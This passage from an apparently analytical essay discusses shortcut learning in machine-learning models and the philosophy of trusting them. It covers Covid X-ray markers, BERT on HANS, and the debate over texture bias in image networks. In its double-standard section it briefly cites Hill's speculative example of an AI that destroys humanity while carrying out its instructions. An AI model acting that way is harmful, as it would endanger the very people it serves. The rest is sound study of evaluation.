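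Some of the cues also worked in the other dataset. In both datasets, patients' positioning differed between positives and negatives, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. So even the performance that the model kept on another hospital's data may have come partly from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing on outside data is not enough and that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their experiment supports the first conclusion, but it doesn't settle whether the explanation has to come from inside the model, since the most convincing evidence about the markers came from swapping them, which anyone able to run the model could have done.

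According to the team's computer science school, doctors probably rarely or never used such models clinically, since they mostly relied on laboratory tests for Covid (Allen School, 2021).

### Rules that work for most sentences

The same problem occurs with text as with images. Natural language inference is the task of determining whether a second sentence follows from the first. For example, "The nurse left" follows from "The nurse who thanked the pilot left". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. That rule gives the right answer in this example, but the wrong one when the first sentence is "The nurse thanked the pilot" and the second is "The pilot thanked the nurse".

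The suspicion came partly from MNLI, a widely used training set, where the rule applied to 2,419 pairs of sentences and gave the right answer for 2,158 of them, or 89%. McCoy and colleagues also considered two narrower rules, one based on an unbroken run of words and the other on a complete grammatical unit. They then wrote templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, called HANS. The rules give the right answer for only half of these pairs.

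BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on pairs where the rules work, depending on the rule, but between 4% and 16% on pairs where they fail. Guessing would have given 50%. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object changed places, as with the nurse and the pilot.

Harder sentences alone don't seem to explain BERT's lopsided results. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to ordinary readers, who were right 75% of the time when the answer was yes and 77% when it was no. People did find HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on both answers.

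Retraining gives another reason to think the ordinary test was at fault. BERT got practically all of HANS right after the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to its training data, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions of the model scored almost the same on the ordinary test but differed by more than 80 percentage points on the pairs where the rules fail. This is another example of underspecification, and it shows that a model can give up a shortcut without losing accuracy.

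But the improved score is harder to interpret than the original failure. When McCoy and colleagues left some sentence types out of the additional training data, BERT handled some of the missing types well and got at least one completely wrong. A developer who trains on the same kinds of constructed input that a buyer uses for testing can therefore pass the test even if the problem remains on other kinds. The buyer should withhold some kinds of input from the developer, just as testers withhold ordinary data.

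BERT is tiny next to the language models of 2026, so we can't assume these percentages hold for current models. But with any model, if a simple rule gives the right answer on nearly all the test cases, a high score can't show whether the model has the ability the test is meant to measure or is just following the rule.

### One flawed component in many models

Developers now often add a small classifier of their own to a foundation model that someone else has trained on a very large dataset. The foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the classifier uses only those numbers. If the foundation model represents images by their labels and logos, every classifier built on it may rely on them too.

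Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such problems in models trained without labels for any particular task. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners.) They built a Covid classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. It was 88.6% accurate on a test that gave positives and negatives equal weight. It classified every NIH image correctly, but was only 75.2% accurate on images from the mixed online collection, where it labelled 10 of the 25 Covid-negative images as positive.

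Kauffmann and colleagues traced this to the foundation model with a technique that shows which parts of two images make the model treat them as similar. For pairs of Covid patients, these parts were often bits of text on the X-rays. Unlike the breakdown by source, the technique didn't require knowing where each image had come from.

They also studied CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text. A classifier built on it identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, partly by using a logo that appeared in the corner of many pictures of garbage trucks. When the researchers put the logo on every picture, accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points, to 80.5%. They then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0%.

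Kauffmann and colleagues' most surprising case was a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a photograph of a product, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good products. It relied too heavily on very fine detail, including background noise. When they switched to better software for shrinking the photographs, which smooths them slightly, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Few people in a factory would think of better image software as a risk, and nobody looking at the photographs could have seen the fine detail that the detector relied on.

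### When test accuracy does carry over

Despite these examples, test accuracy is still some guide to how a model will perform in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which larger models trained on more data did better on a wide range of altered and unfamiliar images, and these gains closely tracked the gains on ordinary tests. Their own results fit this pattern. The fifty copies of ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, and a larger model trained on far more data averaged 86.2%. On ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, the averages were 25.9% and 52.0%. The larger model also did better on every kind of corrupted image they list.

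So a buyer choosing between a weak model and a much stronger one has good reason to expect the stronger one to do better elsewhere too. The ordinary score is far less useful for choosing among models with nearly equal scores. Among the copies of ResNet-50, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was only 0.22, and the true correlation could have been zero. Among copies of the larger model, it was 0.47.

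There are also exceptions where the scores are not so close, such as the pneumonia networks that improved on images from their own hospitals without improving in Indiana. And an acceptance criterion is usually a fixed level, not a ranking. If the clinic needs 90% accuracy and every classifier falls short, it doesn't help much to know that the one with the best test score will probably still be the best.

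An unstable cue can be useful to someone who knows it is unstable. Suppose the seller runs M and L side by side, and their errors are independent. Where the marker matches the diagnosis 98% of the time, the two classifiers agree on about 93% of X-rays, and when they agree they are right 99.9% of the time. A doctor could look more closely at the remaining 7%. At the clinic, where the marker matches only 60% of the time, the two would disagree on 41% of X-rays, so staff would notice the change before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis. This works only if the seller knows which classifier relies on the marker. A single model that combines marker and lungs produces no disagreements for staff to monitor.

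Outside clear cases, it can be hard to tell whether a cue will help or harm. Grote and colleagues argue that this is true of statistical relationships in general, because people often know too little about the causes behind them. DeGrave, one of the Covid researchers, told the Allen School that a model might judge a patient to be elderly and so more likely to have Covid. The association is real, but a doctor who read the output as a finding about the lungs, and also took the patient's age into account, would be counting age twice.

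### Would better tests on outputs have been enough?

Someone who doubts the need to look inside models can answer that all of these failures appeared in the models' outputs. The developers had merely run the wrong tests. This is a strong reply, and the record mostly supports it:

| Failure | Test on outputs that exposed it | What testers needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia networks recognise the hospital | Separate results for each hospital | A record of where each image came from |
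| Covid models rely on markers | Images from elsewhere, then marker swaps | Doubts about how developers had combined the data |
| BERT relies on shared words | Sentences for which the rule fails | A guess at the rule |
| PubMedCLIP relies on text | Separate results for each source | A record of where each image came from |
| CLIP relies on logos | A logo added to every picture | An analysis of how the model compares pictures |
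| Defect detector relies on fine detail | Smoother photographs | An analysis of which details affect its output |

Each of these tests works well once someone suspects the right problem. That suspicion can come from the history of the data, from counting how often a simple rule gives the right answer, or from a pattern in the errors, none of which requires access to the model. In the last two rows, however, the researchers chose the test after analysing how the model used its inputs. Without that analysis, a tester could have tried smoother photographs by chance, but would have had little reason to.

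Two of the three kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe depend on a suspicion of this sort. One kind breaks results down by subgroup, which requires someone to have recorded the feature that defines the subgroup. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives an example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a model can find collapsed lungs by finding drains. Its performance falls when testers exclude the images that show a drain, although the model would be most useful for patients without one. Testers can exclude those images only if someone has noted which ones they are. The other kind of test makes a controlled change to an input, and someone has to decide what to change.

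Testers can also look for a specific cue in the data before anyone builds a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of cue and checks whether they can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones. They could do so from sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of Covid X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging for the three curated datasets, but only for the cues that the networks detect.

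The remaining kind of test that D'Amour and colleagues describe uses data from somewhere else, and the tester doesn't need to suspect a particular flaw. Moving to a new hospital changes the markers, the machines, the positioning and much else at once. This is probably the best test available to a buyer who doesn't know what might be wrong, and the clinic should run it. But it can't detect a model's reliance on a cue that is present in both places, as patients' positioning was in the two Covid datasets. It also needs plenty of confirmed cases from the new hospital, which Indiana didn't have.

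Another way to search for shortcuts without naming them is to remove the information that the task requires and see whether a model can still do it. In language inference, researchers trained models on only one of the two sentences, and the models still predicted the answer far better than chance, so something in that sentence revealed the answer. A developer could test X-rays the same way by covering the lungs in every image and training a classifier on what remains. If it detected pneumonia well, the data would contain a shortcut. But the test would not prove that a classifier trained on whole images uses the shortcut, and it would miss any cue within the lung area, such as the sharpness of the image.

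Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, observe that people often discover flaws of this kind by chance or intuition. They argue that analysing a model's internal workings could find such flaws more systematically, but only with more reliable methods than many now in use. This is an argument about what such methods could do, not experimental evidence of how often inspection finds cues that nobody suspected.

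A few hundred swaps can support the part about markers in the fifth line of the clinic's assurance case. That line also rules out other traces of how the image was made. For those, the clinic should either name in the line the traces it has tested or ask for a different kind of evidence.

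## Whether measured reliability is enough to justify trust

Some philosophers would say the clinic does not need the fifth line. They argue that if the classifier is right often enough, its users are justified in believing its answers, however it arrives at them. This is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Alvin Goldman formulated the most widely discussed version in 1979.

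*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates reliabilism with two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher, one an expert and the other guessing. Reliabilists hold that only the expert's belief is justified, because experts usually get such things right and guessers don't. On their view, the expert doesn't need to be able to explain how she recognised the bird.

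For the acceptance of models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A belief is justified if its source is reliable, meaning usually right.
2. People can establish that a model is reliable without looking inside it.
3. So people can be justified in believing a model's answers without knowing how it works inside. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. Those who accept a model need only be justified in believing its answers.
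5. So acceptance should not require knowledge of the model's internals. (This follows from 3 and 4.)

The conclusion rules out requiring internal evidence, but it doesn't rule out the fifth line, which the clinic can support by swapping markers. A reliabilist who wonders whether the classifier will stay reliable when the markers change has good reason to swap them.

Premise 2 also leaves open the range of cases over which the model has to be reliable. Smart and colleagues mention that dragonflies find water by its polarised light. Crude oil polarises light more strongly than water does, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. The dragonflies' method works very well where there is no oil. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that AI systems are typically reliable over a substantial local range but unreliable over all possible inputs,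 and argues against counting all of them. That seems right, since no model would pass. But someone then has to choose a smaller range and defend the choice on grounds other than the test score.

### Durán's indicators of reliability

Computational reliabilism is a version of the view made for algorithms. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and means by this a tendency to be right, not just a good record so far. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so he proposes three types of indicator:

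| Type of indicator | What it includes | What the clinic might look for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, low error rates, tolerance of new settings, careful handling of data | Results on the seller's X-rays and on its own |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, and scientific concepts, theories or causal structures built into the algorithm | Radiologists' part in designing the classifier and choosing the images |
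| Social construction of reliability | Debate, replication, experiments and testing by the wider community | Trials and reports from other hospitals |

Durán argues that high accuracy alone is not enough to justify trust. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and the network reached an AUC of 0.954. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is, because it had no connection to what psychologists, sociologists and lawyers know about crime.

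This verdict is hard to reconcile with a simple reliabilism, under which a sufficiently reliable face-reading network would justify belief whatever features it used. Durán could answer that existing knowledge about crime gives us reason to doubt that the pattern would hold elsewhere. But he would then be judging the network partly by the features it uses. His second type of indicator includes some of what the demand for right reasons was meant to secure, but as evidence of reliability rather than as a separate requirement.

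He still allows belief in an algorithm that only analyses data, with no scientific theory built in, if the relevant experts later assess its outputs, for instance in clinical trials.

Another of Durán's examples is close to the clinic's problem. A neural network for predicting the risk to pneumonia patients ranked people with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically correct, because hospitals gave these patients more aggressive care and so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the scores to decide who needed care could have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. A reliabilist can fairly reply that the network reliably predicted who would die under existing care, but that nobody had shown it could reliably identify who needed care. However, the problem was revealed by how the model handled asthma, and more test data from the same hospitals would only have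 confirmed the low scores.

Another objection to reliabilism, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that a single gross error can be enough reason to withdraw our trust in a system that is almost always right, even if the error hardly changes its success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the problem with the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software set aside to store it.

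Durán replies that such an error shows that some indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that users should find out which before they give up on the system. If a face-recognition program starts to fail because people are wearing masks, its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or somebody improves the program. This is sensible, but users can do it in time only if they know which conditions the program depends on. In the Ariane case, Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program itself, would have found the fault. That method checks the inside of the system, and engineers can't yet use it to check the reasons of a large neural network.

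### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not certain why it works. Reliabilists can argue that if trials are enough to justify using a drug, tests of a classifier's reliability should be enough to justify trusting it, even if no one can explain how it works.

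Medicine also offers examples of plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In a trial for people at high risk of lung cancer, participants took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, and most of them had a plausible theory behind them.

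Insisting on an explanation can also lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital system sees 10,000 cases of pneumonia and chooses an easily explained classifier that finds 90% of them over an opaque one that finds 95%. It will miss 500 more cases, and it should be able to tell those patients how the choice benefited them.

A drug trial is much stronger evidence than a test score, which weakens the analogy. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or the alternative and compare the outcomes, which shows whether the drug causes the improvement. The seller of the classifier has only compared its answers with existing labels. To match a drug trial, the clinic would have to randomly assign patients to have their X-rays read in the classifier's order or the usual order, then compare how soon each group got treatment.

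Even a good trial's results are most reliable for patients like those in it, and this is a bigger problem for some classifiers than for most drugs. Aspirin acts on bodies, which differ little between hospitals, whereas the marker-only classifier M depends on technicians' habits, which a hospital can change quickly. M could do well in a randomised trial at a hospital with consistent markers and then fail at the clinic. So the medicines give reliabilists a good argument against requiring a full explanation, but no argument for accepting a model on its test accuracy.

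### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that many demands for transparency hold machines to a standard that people could not meet. People often don't know what led to their decisions, and they invent reasons afterwards. Their evidence includes a researcher's remark that a loan officer's decision depends largely on the first few seconds and on how much the officer likes the applicant.

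Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they disagree with others about what kind of explanation it should be. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes three ways to explain what something does: by its physical make-up, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and aims. We use the third way in everyday life. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, we say that she is saving for a house. We don't describe her neurons, and we don't ask judges to explain their decisions that way either. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of automated decisions should be on this everyday level too. They criticise a committee of the UK House of Lords for suggesting in 2018 that some uses of deep neural networks might have to wait until thorough explanations were possible.

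*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, restates the double standard argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, asking it to be more transparent is a mistake. Hill disputes the second premise. The hidden processes in people evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, he argues, so we have a good idea of the mistakes they lead to. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data and for different goals, so they may go wrong in ways nobody has seen before. His examples include new and better-hidden forms of discrimination and, more speculatively, an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions.

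The results on retraining support the point about diversity. A hospital that knows how one radiologist copes with blurred images has some idea how another will, but the findings of D'Amour and colleagues show that it can't assume the same of two classifiers, even if they differ only in their random seed.

If people have less experience of a machine's mistakes, they need more evidence before they rely on it. But wider testing could supply some of that evidence, so transparency isn't necessarily the only remedy. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a double standard, but only for certain kinds of situation.

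Zerilli's later paper *Explaining machine learning decisions* argues that an explanation is often good enough to show whether a decision is justified if it resembles an explanation by beliefs and aims and lets people track how the system behaves. It need not describe the actual computation. The explanation "It looks for cloudy patches in the lungs" would track M's answers on 98% of the seller's X-rays, but would stop tracking them as soon as someone swapped the markers. So even this modest standard requires checking the explanation on inputs that could prove it wrong.

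### Whether anyone wants interpretability for its own sake

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is an important "black box problem". She argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so they are of little use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. On this view, people seldom want interpretability itself. A hospital wants to miss fewer cases of pneumonia, and a regulator wants no discrimination. Both can measure these outcomes directly, and a model that everyone understands could still do badly on either.

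This is a good reason not to write "the model shall be interpretable" into an acceptance criterion. It is a weaker objection to the fifth line, which makes a definite claim that a test could refute. And sometimes people can't aim directly at what they want because they don't yet know what to measure, as with the defect detector that relied on fine detail.

Explanations may have other uses. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still make teams of doctors and AI more accurate and help doctors justify their decisions. A hospital can measure whether explanations bring these benefits there, so Krishnan could accept this point without giving up her own argument.

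### Vandenburgh's argument from knowledge

Vandenburgh accepts that users of an accurate model may be justified in believing its answers. He denies that this is enough for trust:

1. To trust a model is to treat its answer as sufficient for belief, without further inquiry.
2. It is appropriate to believe something in this way only if one is in a position to know it.
3. Someone knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false.
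4. If a model relies on the wrong features, its answer could easily have been false even when it is true.
5. So nobody should trust such a model, even if it is usually right.

Philosophers call the third premise the safety condition, in a sense that has nothing to do with safety engineering. It concerns possible situations, or "worlds", and how close they are to the actual one. Write w for the actual situation, d(w, w′) for the distance between it and another situation w′, and ε for the largest distance that still counts as close. The answer "pneumonia" is safe if

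for every w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the model answers "pneumonia", the patient has pneumonia in w′.

Three thought experiments support the argument. In the first, a clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. Their belief that it is 8:14 is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right. But a minute later the clock would have produced the same belief, and it would have been false, so the person doesn't know the time. A classifier can be right about a patient in the same way. Suppose M reports pneumonia because of a ward marker, and the patient does have pneumonia. M would have given the same answer if her lungs had been clear. Unlike the stopped clock, though, M is working exactly as its training shaped it.

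The second case is therefore a closer match. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Anyone who blamed Blue Bus for every such crash would be right about 80% of the time. Yet most people think a court should not hold the company liable on this evidence, because the evidence has no connection to this particular crash. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will be right about 98% of the time, but its outputs will give almost no information about any patient. M does use something from the patient's own X-ray, but only to place her in a group in which pneumonia is common.

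In the third case, someone drives through an area full of realistic papier-mâché barn fronts, happens to look at one of the few real barns, and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and he is responding to the right features, but he could easily have been looking at a fake, so he doesn't know that it is a barn. Vandenburgh's medical version is a Covid detector that also reports Covid in patients with SARS. If it flags every patient with either disease and nobody else, 99% of its alarms are correct in a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, but only 67% are correct if there are 50 SARS patients instead of one.

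The barn example complicates the case for the fifth line. A detector that confuses Covid with SARS may still be looking only at the lungs, so it could fully satisfy the fifth line and still give its users no knowledge in the second hospital. Users there need the detector to be tested on local patients.

### Which situations count as close

Vandenburgh shows why developers can't measure how close two situations are by comparing images pixel by pixel. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel would have changed. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two patients' images would be identical even though their situations were very different. So people have to judge closeness case by case.

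His own examples suggest two different standards for when a possibility counts as close. In one example, a model tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background. He counts this model as unsafe, however well it does in nature, because a warbler in front of water is a similar input and the model would call it a gull. By this standard, a possibility is close if it results from changing the bird and leaving everything else alone. In discussing SARS, however, he suggests that a possibility is close when it is likely enough, given the model's answer and the place where people are using it. By that standard, if warblers almost never go near water, a warbler in front of water is not close and the model's answers are safe.

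If closeness depends on probability, the safety condition is nearly the same as the reliabilist requirement that the model's answers are usually right where it is used. Whether an answer counts as safe then also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose a possibility is close when its probability is above 2%, and a classifier mistakes 30 other conditions for pneumonia, each of which accounts for 1% of its alarms. None of the 30 is close, so the classifier's correct alarms are safe, even though 30% of its alarms are false. If we group the 30 conditions as one possibility, its probability is 30%, and the same correct alarms are unsafe.

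If closeness depends on similarity instead, the safety condition requires more than reliability, but it may be too strict. Take the lung-based classifier L, which is right 95% of the time in any hospital. Suppose many of its false alarms come from old scars that look like pneumonia. Any patient it correctly flags has a close counterpart with a scar, whom it would flag wrongly, so under the safety condition none of its alarms provides knowledge. The same would be true of a radiologist who sometimes mistakes scars for pneumonia, yet few people would conclude that her diagnoses are worthless.

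Reliabilists can also say that reliability covers possible cases as well as actual ones. For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases if they occur, and that range may include X-rays with swapped markers. Reliability still differs from safety because it is an average, so a few errors within the range don't matter, whereas safety concerns the particular answer the user receives. But much of the practical disagreement is then about which cases belong in the range, and both sides could settle parts of it by examining the clinic's markers and patients.

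Even if the argument succeeds, it supports examining a model's internals only indirectly, because safety depends on what the model would answer in other situations. Vandenburgh recommends using interpretation to look for such situations, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their Covid models, and then testing the model on them. When the interpretation and the answers conflict, as in his toy model with x and y, he goes by the answers. His argument therefore makes a stronger case for testing models on constructed inputs than for examining their internals.

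The second premise is also open to doubt, because people often act on probabilities without claiming to know. If the classifier only decides which X-rays the radiologist reads first, its answer is a reason to look sooner, and nobody treats it as sufficient for belief. The premise fits much better if the classifier sends patients home, since nobody will examine those X-rays further.

### A moral objection to correct decisions

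Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan because of her postal code, and she would have failed to repay it. The model was right, and it may be right about nearly everyone. She can still complain that the bank judged her by her neighbours. Vandenburgh says at the end of his paper that people can reasonably object to decisions about them that rest on the wrong features. Unlike his main argument, this objection doesn't depend on any claim about knowledge or error.

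Smart and colleagues develop a related moral argument. They accept reliabilism about belief, and think the usual calls for explainability are probably misplaced there. But they hold that a decision that seriously affects someone also needs a moral justification, which reliability can't provide. The person must be able to challenge the decision, new information must be able to overturn it, and somebody must be answerable for it. A prisoner with a high risk score can't tell the model about extenuating circumstances. The score may show how often people in a large group are arrested again, but not why this prisoner would be.

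If this is right, premise 4 of the reliabilist argument is false for such decisions, because users need more than justification for believing the model's answers. But as a remedy, Smart and colleagues propose carefully designed human procedures around the model, such as ways to appeal, rather than a way to see inside it.

To appeal a decision, a person needs some information about what counted against them. Durán describes a patient whose pets' prescriptions were under her name. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for drug misuse, wrongly flagged her as going from doctor to doctor for drugs. To contest the flag, she had to find out that those prescriptions were among the features behind her score, but she didn't need the system's weights.

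Some moral considerations favour accuracy over right reasons. A bank that replaces an accurate model with one that uses only acceptable features may refuse more people who would have repaid, and they too have a complaint. The moral case for right reasons is also weaker where a model doesn't judge anyone. A patient whose X-ray moves up the queue because of a marker has hardly been wronged, although a patient who waits longer as a result might feel wronged.

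### What each side has to concede

Reliabilists have to concede that the seller's 97% doesn't establish the kind of reliability their argument needs. They must say which cases the classifier has to get right and why the test covers them, which is hard to do without some idea of what the classifier responds to. Durán has largely conceded this already by treating accuracy as only one of several indicators. Reliabilists also have no answer to the woman refused a loan, because her complaint isn't about how often the bank is right.

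Vandenburgh's argument supports those who insist on right reasons less than they might expect. It doesn't show that anyone must examine a model's internals, and it applies fully only where people act on an answer without checking it. It also needs a usable standard for which situations count as close. For the clinic, this could be a list of situations that staff agree could easily arise, such as a ward patient with clear lungs or an outpatient with an old scar. A reliabilist could agree to measure reliability over the same list.

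## Texture bias as a test case

An acceptance criterion about a model's reasons must rest on a finding about what models respond to, and researchers may understand that finding differently a few years later. According to one of the best-known findings, convolutional neural networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by their texture, whereas people go by shape. These networks were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Suppose a regulator had read about this finding in 2019 and decided to approve only classifiers that go by shape.

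### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 texture images, three per category, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly. Then they used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the style of another, to make 1,280 combinations, including one with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

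Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same pictures. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

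Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to use shape by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more accurate than the standard network under most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, although its training images included none of them. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A version trained on both kinds of image and then further on ordinary ones reached 76.7%.

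Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from the training data rather than the networks' design, and that standard networks may be relying on a shortcut. They attributed the better handling of distortions to the use of shape. The regulator would therefore have had a measure of the bias, a human score to compare it with, a way for developers to comply and a reason to expect safer models. The rule would have required right reasons in the expert sense, since it would have favoured the features that people use.

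### What the training data contributes

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) studied the causes of texture bias in more detail in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Developers usually train these networks on random crops, which can be as small as 8% of a photograph. A small crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on crops from the centre instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

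They also tried changes that resemble what people see in everyday life. Distorting colours, adding blur and noise, using larger crops and training for longer raised the shape bias to 62.2% without any painted images. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, but accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories rose from 22.4% to 30.5%.

Another of their experiments shows that internal evidence can mislead. They trained probes to read shape and texture from the activations of a ResNet-50 as it processed the conflict pictures. Near the end of the network, a probe could identify the shape 66.2% of the time, compared with about 6% by guessing. Yet the network gave the shape's category for only about 16% of such pictures. A developer who offered the probe's result as proof that the network classifies by shape would have been wrong, because a network can represent a feature but hardly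 use it.

### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the cue-conflict design:

- The "texture" in the pictures also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so there was much more texture than shape for a network to respond to.
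- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their own experiment used ordinary photographs, in which the features don't conflict. They weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as an ear or a wheel (local shape). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

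They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of each photograph, and they chose from a grid of category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
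| Standard ResNet-50 | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 with modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy without local shape, far more than it lost without texture. The same architecture lost only 38% without local shape after modern training. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. But not all newer networks improved in this way, and EfficientNet lost 76% of its accuracy without local shape.

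Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and that the standard ones rely mainly on local shape. Their results only partly support this. The standard ResNet-50 still lost 20% of its accuracy without texture, while people lost 2%, so it depended on texture more than people do. The treatments also differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the squares meet. In a check with an 8 × 8 grid, drawing those edges on unshuffled photographs reduced the standard network's score to 54%, and shuffling reduced it to 7%, so the edges probably explain some, but not all, of the loss.

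The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. These may contain more clues than usual, so losing one may do less harm. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture was therefore more important than the results on the 800 photographs suggested, though local shape was still more important than texture in 88% of the categories.

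Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape might therefore be texture under the earlier definition. Both experiments fit the view that the standard networks rely on local detail more than people do.

### Preferring a cue and depending on it

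The two experiments also measure different quantities. Cue conflict measures which feature a network follows when two features point to different answers. Suppression measures how much accuracy a network loses when one feature is weakened and the others still point to the right answer.

A network can prefer texture whenever it conflicts with shape, yet lose no accuracy when texture is removed. Suppose that a photograph of a cat gives a toy network 3 units of texture evidence and 2 units of shape evidence for "cat". The network chooses the category with the most evidence, as long as that category has at least 1 unit. If the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 units and "cat" gets 2, so the network always answers "elephant" and has a shape bias of 0%. Removing the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat leaves 2 units of shape evidence, which is enough for the network to answer "cat".

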